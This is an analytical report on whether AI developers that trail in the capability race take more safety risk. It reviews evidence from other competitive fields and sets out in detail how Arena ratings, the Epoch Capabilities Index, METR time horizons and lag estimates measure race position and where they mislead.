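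At the same weight, athletes were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to the pressure of leading. The extra 1.8 kg they attempted in sixth place lowered their chance of success by only about two points. Leaders therefore failed more often even though they took less risk, so counting failures would have made them look like the bigger risk-takers. This is another reason not to judge AI developers' caution by counting accidents.

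Other competitions don't always show this pattern. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* reports on a natural experiment in which professional teams started a two-stage tournament from unequal positions. The results did not support the theoretical prediction that teams that were behind would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose. AI developers also make decisions as groups, so the weightlifting study may not apply to them.

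Weightlifters also differ from AI developers in that they know exactly where they rank, often have more than a dozen rivals, and suffer the consequences of a failed lift themselves. Investment funds are closer to AI developers in one respect, because other people bear much of the loss. Genakos and Pagliero cite two earlier studies which found that mutual funds with poor results by mid-year then made more volatile investments. But a fund's clients agree to let it risk their money, while an AI accident could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

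In a 2017 World Economic Forum article, Genakos suggested that a drug company falling behind in a patent race may also start exploring riskier projects. This was an illustration rather than a finding, and the risk in question was that a project would fail, not that a finished drug would harm patients.

### Do companies that are behind try harder?

Researchers often study races between companies in the disk-drive industry because progress there is easy to measure. According to *Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company whose drives stored the most data in a given space could take significant market share from its competitors. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that companies behind the leader innovated more, after accounting for technological opportunities, limits on financing, and companies entering or leaving the industry.

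The effect was weaker among companies that made drives for their own computers and when many new companies were entering the market. In both cases, rivals' moves probably mattered less to a company's decisions. Similarly, an AI developer that mainly uses its models in its own products may care less about its rank than one that sells access to them.

Lerner's study supports only part of the position version, because he measured innovation rather than safety. A company can work harder on a new product without testing it less, just as a follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model can race without adding danger. The harm from a faulty disk drive, such as lost data, is also unlikely to spread far beyond its buyers.

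A company may also be slow to innovate because it is already successful. Igami (2013) studied disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and estimated that at least 51% of established companies' delay in moving to new products, compared with newcomers, came from *cannibalization*, in which a new product takes sales from a company's existing ones. Newcomers had no old products to protect, so they could move first without being desperate to catch up. AI developers could differ in a similar way, depending on their businesses. A company that owns a search engine could lose advertising revenue if its chatbot draws people away from it, while a start-up without a search engine would not face that loss.

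Later research also suggests that trailing companies don't always catch up. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* combines a model of races over several generations of products with data on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. Small companies brought their own innovations to market when they started a new generation or improved a young one, but in mature generations they tended to license them instead, and the leaders stayed ahead. If AI follows the same pattern, the effect of being behind could depend on when researchers measure it as well as on the size of the gap.

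### Competition when nobody can see who is ahead

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and they compete to publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies how this competition affects the quality of their work. The field suits this question because a public database, the Protein Data Bank, scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. This score measures a structure's quality separately from its importance.

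The study cannot test whether being behind makes teams take more risk, because teams work in secret and usually don't know whether they are ahead or behind. Hill and Stein instead measured how much competition a project was likely to attract, using what scientists knew about a protein beforehand to predict how often others would cite the work. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this measure with projects at the 10th.

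The more promising projects were about 60% more likely to involve rival teams working on the same structure at the same time. Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Promising proteins might simply be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals and had less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures also fell on promising projects, but by less. The difference between these groups and other teams suggests that competition lowered quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

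The perceived threat of a rival mattered more than whether a race took place. Structures that turned out to be in a race were only slightly lower in quality than others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hill and Stein explain that whether a race occurred is a poor measure of how worried a team was at the time. A ranking of AI developers could have the same weakness if managers respond to rumours about a rival's unreleased model.

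A survey experiment gives more direct evidence. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that the chance of a rival team working on something very similar was either below 10% or above 90%. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months on average, versus 17 months for the others. They also scored 3.4% lower on a list of six quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences, expecting a rival also shortened projects in every field and lowered the quality score in most of them.

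The time fell by about a third, but the number of planned checks barely changed. A shorter schedule is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer has dropped particular safety tests. The developer may still do each test less thoroughly, which the survey could not measure because its answers were "yes", "maybe" and "no".

These results support a broad form of the closeness version, in which people rush when they expect strong competition, but they don't show that a narrower gap makes people rush more. Losing is also less harmful in structural biology than it might be for an AI developer. Hill and Stein also found, in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work. Competition seems to affect quality even when second place is worth a lot, but a company that expected to go bankrupt if it lost might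 respond differently.

Rushed science can harm outsiders by slowing later research. About 35% of the structures from ordinary teams fell short of a proposed standard of sharpness for designing drugs. Later teams recovered most of the quality lost to competition by producing better versions, but they usually had to start from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Some mistakes by AI developers could also be fixed by spending more money, but others, such as releasing a dangerous open-weight model, would be permanent.

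## What do leaderboard ranks and capability scores measure?

An AI developer's rank depends on which measure is used, unlike a weightlifter's, which appears on a single scoreboard. In mid-November 2026, Google led the text leaderboard on Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. Anthropic led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with OpenAI close behind, but OpenAI had no model in Arena's top 20. A researcher could therefore count OpenAI as a leader using the ECI or a laggard using Arena.

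### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena presents its text leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat, and by 22 November 2026 the leaderboard had more than 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

Simple win rates would be misleading because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating *R*. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

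*P* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>).

A model's win rate against another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A model that leads by 20 points wins about 53% of comparisons, and one that leads by 100 points wins 64%.

Arena calculates the ratings that best explain all the votes. It can rank two models without comparing them directly, because if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula puts A above C. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if the votes are an unbiased sample and chains of comparisons connect all the models.

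Arena also has to correct for voters' biases. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

### What a rank hides

The table shows four models from Arena's text leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The last column follows from the formula.

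| Rank | Developer | Rating | Plausible ranks | Expected wins against the top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 1–3 | – |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 1–8 | 48% |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 3–10 | 47% |
| 23 | OpenAI | 1485 ± 4 | 13–34 | 44% |

The top-ranked model is probably better liked than the fourth, but a user comparing the two would prefer the fourth nearly half the time. Even OpenAI's best model, ranked 23rd, would win 44% of its comparisons with the top model.

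OpenAI's rank looks especially bad because its rivals have many models on the leaderboard. Of the 22 models ranked above OpenAI, nine are Anthropic's, seven are Google's, five are Meta's and one is Moonshot's. If each developer counts only once, OpenAI is fifth.

A model's rank can also fall because a rival releases a new model. Meta's Muse Wonder was third in mid-November with 1,511 points. By 22 November it had 1,512 points but was fourth, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon had joined the leaderboard just above it. A researcher using model ranks would record that Meta had fallen behind, although its model was as popular as before and Meta was still second among developers.

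The gaps between ratings depend partly on how Arena calculates them. When Arena leaves out ties, the gap between first and fourth place grows from 19 points to 24.

Popularity also differs from capability. On 22 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on the leaderboard, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined in February. Gemini 4 Argon was 18 points ahead of Fable 5.2, although it trails Fable 5.2 by 8 points on the ECI. This may be because everyday questions are too easy to show the difference between the strongest models, so voters choose on style.

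### Can developers game the leaderboard?

Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

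Publishing only the best of several scores inflates a model's rating even if the versions submitted are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

Arena replied that the difference between the two identical copies' scores was statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer that can keep the higher score still benefits from the noise.

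The two sides disagree about how large the benefit is. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper reports the results inconsistently. In one place it gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

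A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. Models with about 3,000 votes have a margin of error of about 11 points, which implies a standard error of 5.6 points if that is a 95% margin. Among 50 identical versions of a model, the highest score would on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 13 points, too high.

An 11-point gain is a small change in score, since it raises a model's win rate against an evenly matched opponent from 50% to 52%. But it can change the model's rank considerably. On 22 November, 11 extra points would have moved Fable 5.2 from eighth place to third.

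A developer that tests 27 versions benefits partly from luck, but it may also find a version that voters really do prefer, and that advantage will last. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But choosing the most popular version makes rank a less reliable measure of race position, because that version may not be the most capable. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that one of its Llama 4 entries was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

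Private testing also gives developers more of the voters' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can get much better at one kind of test without becoming more capable overall.

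Arena has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, it has labelled the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. It also removes votes from people with abnormal voting patterns. Developers that preview a model on Arena must confirm in writing that they will release the same model to the public. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly retired 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

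Arena has not adopted the main recommendations, which were to limit the number of private versions and publish every score. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions, within the capacity of Arena's systems, and get the results privately. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* reports that some of the developers Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that anyone has bought a better rank.

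### How Epoch AI calculates the ECI

The ECI doesn't depend on voters. Epoch AI collects models' scores on many *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and fits one formula to all of them:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>).

Here *C* is the model's capability, its ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *α*, controls how quickly scores rise with capability.

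Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (*α* = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (*α* = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula lets Epoch AI compare models tested on different benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI. The second score is higher, but both correspond to an ECI of 150. Epoch AI can work out how the two benchmarks compare because other models have been tested on both. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

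The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 5-point gap, such as Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra in early November, can produce a larger or smaller difference in test scores depending on the benchmark's slope. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 169, GPT-6 Astra should score 50%. Fable 5.2 should score 60% if that benchmark has the same slope as WeirdML, or 74% if it has the same slope as ARC-AGI.

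Epoch AI estimates uncertainty with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each model's capability. The ECI is the average of that range. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% *credible interval*, which has a 90% chance of containing the model's true capability if the formula is right. The intervals account for some benchmarks being noisier than others. The two models that fix the scale have no interval, so every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its score relative to those two.

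*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier version of the method, with error bars that were harder to interpret. They showed how far a model's capability score could move before the formula fitted the data 5% worse, so they can't be read as probabilities.

To tell whether two developers are tied, a researcher needs the uncertainty of the gap between their scores. If both were scored on the same benchmarks, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty could move both scores in the same direction and leave the gap nearly unchanged. The two scores' intervals could therefore overlap even if the developers aren't tied.

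A model's ECI can also change when Epoch AI adds results for other models. A researcher studying how developers reacted to their positions should save the scores published at the time, because a later revision could change who seems to have been behind when a developer made a decision.

### Where the ECI can mislead

The strongest models already score near the maximum on many benchmarks. By the formula, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 should both score above 99% on ARC-AGI, so their results on it would barely differ. Harder benchmarks help, but few models do well on them at first, which makes their difficulty hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates that difficulty. The ECI may therefore be least reliable near the frontier, where a small gap can decide who is ahead.

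A single number also can't capture every skill. When Ho and colleagues compared real scores with the formula's predictions, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. These errors would look random if one number were enough, but they follow a pattern by developer, which suggests a second dimension of ability on which Claude models stand out. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers have different priorities.

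The choice of benchmarks therefore affects a developer's measured race position. Adding more coding tests could raise Anthropic's ECI even if its models stayed the same. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so researchers can check whether a developer is behind in all three or only in some. Specialised models can have a low ECI despite being very good in their own field.

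Some scores may also be too high because developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, these models should do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and the ECI would understate how far behind they are. This could affect a test of the claim, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all publish open-weight models and trail the frontier.

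Developers can also choose which results to report. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using scores from independent leaderboards.

### How METR's measure differs

To measure capability, METR, the evaluator that investigated the July break-in, records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

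METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A developer that leads on tests with clear right answers may not lead on open-ended work like this.

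METR's measure and the ECI show broadly similar progress over time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. But this comparison included older and newer models, and newer models tend to do better on both measures. A study of race position has to compare models from about the same time, which can be much harder.

Three models from spring 2025 show how different the orderings can be. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI, and the time horizons come from tdko's forum comment on METR's results, in *tdko's shortform*.

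| Model | Developer | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 146.2 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | OpenAI | 144.3 | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 139.9 | 80 minutes |

Google was first on the ECI and last on time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4, so its time horizon should have been about 2.4 times as long, but it was only half as long. METR's tasks at the time were mostly about software, so the shortfall may reflect Gemini's weaker coding.

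METR also doesn't test every model. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity can delay a measurement or lead METR to skip a release. A researcher who relied only on time horizons might have no record of where some developers stood when they made important safety decisions.

### Which measure suits which question?

Ranks are most useful for studying publicity and customers. Singh and colleagues say Arena greatly influences the media and the AI industry, so losing first place could put pressure on a developer even if the gap is only a few points. Medal places mattered to the weightlifters in a similar way. A researcher testing this should rank developers by their best models, so that one company's many releases don't push another down the list.

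Arena's ratings are better than its ranks for measuring how much users prefer one model to another. The gap in ratings may be the relevant measure for a developer whose main business is a consumer chatbot. For one that mainly sells coding tools, Epoch AI's software engineering score is probably closer to what its customers care about.

The ECI is the best of these measures for testing theories about the size of a capability gap, such as the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues. A developer ranked second could be 1 point behind the leader or 20 points behind, and it may still have a realistic chance of winning only if the gap is 1 point. Researchers therefore need scores rather than ranks to look for the hump shape, in which developers at a middle distance behind the leader take the most risk.

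METR's measure is more relevant to the exposure version of the claim, because a model that can speed up AI research may create dangers that developers haven't faced before. But a time horizon is the length of a task, and converting a gap in task length into the number of months a developer is behind requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving. Public scores also leave out unreleased models.

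## How many months behind is a developer?

Lag expresses a capability gap in months, which are easier to interpret than points on the ECI. A developer three months behind might hope to catch up with one good model or by skipping three months of testing. But researchers define lag in several ways. On 23 April 2026, Meta was between 2.5 and 7.8 months behind OpenAI, depending on the method and on when Epoch AI calculated the scores.

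### What counts as having caught up?

Epoch AI's estimates compare groups of models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open-weight models with the best closed models, whose weights the public can't download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they:

1. found the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far;
2. found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than it;
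3. counted the time since that date.

The average was four months.

The lag depends heavily on what "significantly better" means. Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates every model's ECI from each one. If the open-weight model beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, it counts as having caught up. If its main score had to be higher instead, the lag would be six months.

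For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's May table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind under the strict rule. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in 6% of the samples, it would count as having caught up with that model. Its lag would then be 4.3 months, measured from 11 December, when OpenAI released the slightly better GPT-5.2 Pro.

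The 5% rule resolves uncertainty in laggards' favor, so it helps them more when scores are noisy. A model with few test results could look closer to the frontier just because its score is uncertain. This would bias a comparison of developers if outsiders test some companies' models less than others'.

Researchers can also divide the capability gap by the frontier's speed. Open-weight models trailed by 8 ECI points on average over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, the lag is

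12 × 8/14 ≈ 6.9 months.

Epoch AI used another rule to compare American and Chinese models, treating scores within 1 point of each other as equal. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two averages don't show that Chinese models are further behind than open-weight models in general, because the estimates use different rules and cover different periods.

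The US–China lag ranged from 4 to 14 months, and the maximum partly reflects a slow period at the frontier. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the ECI for about a year. By July 2026, no other model had led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V2 was only 3 points behind the leader when it came out in May 2024, but the frontier had passed its level 14 months earlier. Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly further behind, at 4 points, when it came out two years later, but the frontier had passed its level less than three months earlier.

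Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. A study that covers the time before and after that change should not convert points into months at a single rate.

### Does the lag depend on the skill?

When GPT-6 Astra first topped the ECI, it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software engineering, according to Lee. If software engineering scores also rise by 14 points a year, OpenAI was about 2.6 months behind in that skill while leading overall.

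The estimate that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity comes from a specialised version of the ECI. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it in October 2026, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a shorter lag for an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the general ECI, the frontier had passed GLM-5.2's score seven months before its release. Part of the difference may come from how each lag is defined, since doing "about as well" is a looser standard than scoring strictly higher.

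The lag may have shrunk in cyber skills while growing in general capability. In AISI's cyber tests, the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI estimated the lag in general capability at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The two organisations use different methods, so the contrast is only suggestive.

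The measured lag depends on the index, even among general-purpose scores. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated the lag of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, by finding the American models that scored just above and just below it. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight, and scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

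These lags are all backward-looking: they measure how long ago the frontier was where the laggard is now. A forward-looking lag is the time the laggard will need to reach the present frontier. On current trends, scaling01 expected Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. Such a forecast is less certain than a backward-looking estimate, but it is more relevant to the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a laggard gambles only if it has a realistic chance of winning.

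### How far behind are individual developers?

A group's lag is the lag of its best member, so it can hide how far behind the others are. Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after the frontier had passed its level, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. On the same day, Z.ai was 7.9 months behind and DeepSeek was 11.3 months behind. Testing whether lagging developers take more safety risk therefore requires figures for each company.

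A calculation posted on a forum in early 2026 estimated each developer's lag by assuming that the frontier gains 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, and working out when that trend line had reached the developer's best score. Meta's lag ranged from 5.0 months in July 2024 to 19.5 months in February 2026. xAI's fell from 11.5 months in April 2025 to 1.0 month that July. With swings this large, researchers could check whether the two companies' safety grades changed as well.

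A trend line can exaggerate small gaps because it keeps rising even when nobody has released a better model. The forum calculation puts OpenAI 5.7 months behind at one point in September 2024. Yet before OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, its best model was only about 1 point below the leader.

A developer's lag grows by one day each day until the developer releases a better model, and then it drops at once. The table shows this *sawtooth* pattern for Meta in 2026, using Epoch AI's September scores and counting lag from the day the frontier passed Meta's best model.

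| Meta's release | ECI | Lag the day before | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | 152.56 | 18.8 months | 4.6 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | 154.33 | 7.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.16 | 7.8 months | 5.9 months |

Before April, Meta's best model on the ECI was a version of Llama 4 from a year earlier. Meta presumably improved its unreleased models during that year, but its measured lag didn't reflect this until Muse Spark came out.

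Tiny differences in score can also change the lag by months. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.16, just above GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07. If it had scored 0.1 points lower, its lag on release day would have been 7.8 months instead of 5.9. Epoch AI's rules for treating close scores as equal don't remove this problem, because a tiny difference can also determine whether two scores count as equal.

Measuring lag on a single date is risky for the same reason. Between 8 and 16 July 2026, xAI, Meta and Moonshot each released their best model yet, during a run of launches that Artificial Analysis (2026) said had changed the trade-off between intelligence and cost. Moonshot's lag fell overnight from 7.9 months to 4.4. A researcher who measured every developer's lag on 1 July would have done so shortly before all three companies' lags dropped.

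The best time to record lag is before a safety decision. Developers make many of these decisions in the weeks before a release, when their lag is longest. The release shortens the lag, so measuring it on release day would understate the pressure on the developer when it was deciding how much to test.

A rival's release can widen a developer's gap while barely changing its lag. When Fable 5.2 was released in November 2026, Google's gap widened by 5 points, but its lag grew by only a day because the frontier had already passed Gemini 4 Argon. The gap is therefore better for testing whether a rival's sudden advance makes a developer take risks, while the lag is better for testing the effect of having been behind for a long time.

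### A worked example

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, two weeks after Meta released Muse Spark. The table compares the two models using scores that Epoch AI published in May and scores from September. The ranges in brackets are Epoch AI's intervals. The first estimate of lag divides the gap in scores by the frontier's pace, which is 1.25 points a month for the May scores and the newer estimate of 14 points a year for the September ones. The second is the time since the frontier passed Muse Spark's score.

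| | May 2026 scores | September 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 (155.79–167.47) | 161.71 (158.95–164.88) |
| Muse Spark | 155.11 (151.48–163.68) | 152.56 (150.73–156.58) |
| Gap | 4.24 points | 9.15 points |
| Lag, from the gap and the pace | 3.4 months | 7.8 months |
| Lag on 23 April, from dates | 2.5 months | 5.1 months |

The models stayed the same, but both estimates of the lag at least doubled. By September, Epoch AI's recalculations had raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by 2.4 points and lowered Muse Spark's by 2.6. The change of pace made little difference, since the September gap would still equal 7.3 months at 1.25 points a month.

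In May, the two models' intervals overlapped widely, so the size of Meta's lag was unclear. By September, the intervals no longer overlapped. Overlap alone doesn't show that two models are tied, but *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI's newer statistical method lets researchers compare two models directly.

The September scores are probably the better guide to how capable the models were in April. But Meta's managers could only have reacted to the scores published at the time.

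Meta's position changed again in the autumn. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that Meta's new model scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Meta's lag on that index was therefore the time since Opus 5.5 came out, which was less than three months because Anthropic had released the previous version, Opus 5, in late July. The lag on the ECI could be quite different, since Opus 5.5 and Astra had the same ECI that month.

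### When caution looks like lag

A more basic flaw is that estimates from release dates measure distance from the *public frontier*, the highest capability of any released model, and a developer can be well ahead of its latest release. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Suppose the leader spends *a* months testing a model between finishing and releasing it, and the laggard spends *b* months. Then

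public lag = true lag + *b* − *a*.

Every extra month of testing by the laggard adds a month to its public lag. If two developers finish equally good models on the same day, and one tests for a month and the other for four, the second will look three months behind. A researcher would then find that the developer that seemed to be behind did more testing, even if race position had no effect on how long either developer tested.

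This kind of reverse causation can also hide a real position effect, because it puts careful companies at the back of the public ranking.

Caution by the leader has the opposite effect, making the measured lag shorter than the true one. scaling01 suggests that American developers test their models more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and that the true lag between the two countries could therefore be about a month longer than measured.

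Counting a withheld model can move a developer from behind to ahead. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. It gave selected partners access so that they could find and fix bugs before the public got a similar model. Anthropic's best public model that day, Claude Opus 4.6, was 3.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI, and the frontier had passed Opus 4.6's level 3.8 months earlier. But scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored about 161, roughly 2 points ahead of OpenAI's best public model.

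The decision to restrict Mythos Preview could therefore be evidence for or against the position version of the claim, that developers take more safety risk when they are behind. On public scores, the developer was nearly four months behind and still held back its best model, which contradicts the claim. If Mythos Preview counts, the developer was probably ahead and could wait without falling behind, which fits the claim. OpenAI may also have had better unreleased models, in which case the comparison that includes Mythos Preview would be wrong too.

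Google's staged release of Gemini 4 Argon had a shorter delay. Partners got the model on 30 September 2026 and the public got it on 13 October, which added 13 days to Google's public lag. That is small compared with a six-month lag, but it could change which developer is ahead when the leaders are only weeks apart.

The developer doesn't always control a model's availability. According to Towards AI's *TAI #209*, the US government took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, soon after its release, in a dispute over whether people could get around its safeguards. Fable 5 had just taken first place on the ECI. A researcher who counted only publicly available models would have put Anthropic back behind OpenAI by more than three months, although Anthropic's capabilities hadn't changed.

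### Can better records solve the problem?

One remedy is to date each model from the end of its training instead of its release. Developers rarely publish that date, but Anthropic disclosed that its staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Even that date is uncertain, because the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described. scaling01 used the April announcement date because nobody knew when other developers' models had become available internally, and using the earlier date for Anthropic alone would have exaggerated its lead.

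Using training dates also doesn't remove all the effects of caution. A developer that delayed the start of a training run for safety reasons would still look behind. The end date may also be unclear, because developers often keep training a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of its other skills.

Developers' own test scores are another possible remedy. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, and scaling01 converted Anthropic's score for Mythos Preview to Epoch AI's scale, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Those 8 points are equal to about seven months of progress at the frontier's current pace, so the estimate can't show precisely how far ahead Anthropic was. At the bottom of the range, Mythos Preview would have been about level with GPT-5.4 Pro. Companies also choose which internal scores to publish.

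Independent scores exist for some restricted models, but often for only one skill. According to Epoch AI, a model with too few results for a general ECI can still get a cybersecurity score if it has taken enough hacking tests. Mythos Preview scored 165 on the cybersecurity index, and GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 162. These scores support the idea that Anthropic was ahead in cybersecurity, though it may not have been ahead in other skills.

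Evaluators such as AISI and METR could fill some of the gaps if developers gave them early access to every major model. They could run the same tests on every company's models and record when each model first reached a certain level. But if only the more cautious developers gave early access, their models would have earlier dates than their rivals'. This would reverse the bias, making cautious developers appear further ahead than they are.

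Researchers can at least calculate each developer's position twice, first from public release dates and then from the date of each model's earliest known use. If the link between position and safety changes direction, as it does for Anthropic in April 2026, they shouldn't rely on either result alone. Even if the direction stays the same, models that aren't publicly known could have affected the result, especially at companies that disclose little about internal work.

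## Do compute and talent flows show position better than model scores?

Computing power, or *compute*, and talent flows do not show where a developer stands today better than model scores do, but they can give an early sign that it is about to catch up or fall back. A released model is an *output*, while compute and skilled staff are *inputs* the developer can use to make its next model. However, outsiders' estimates of compute are too rough to separate close rivals, and researchers change jobs for many reasons, sometimes including a developer's attitude to safety.

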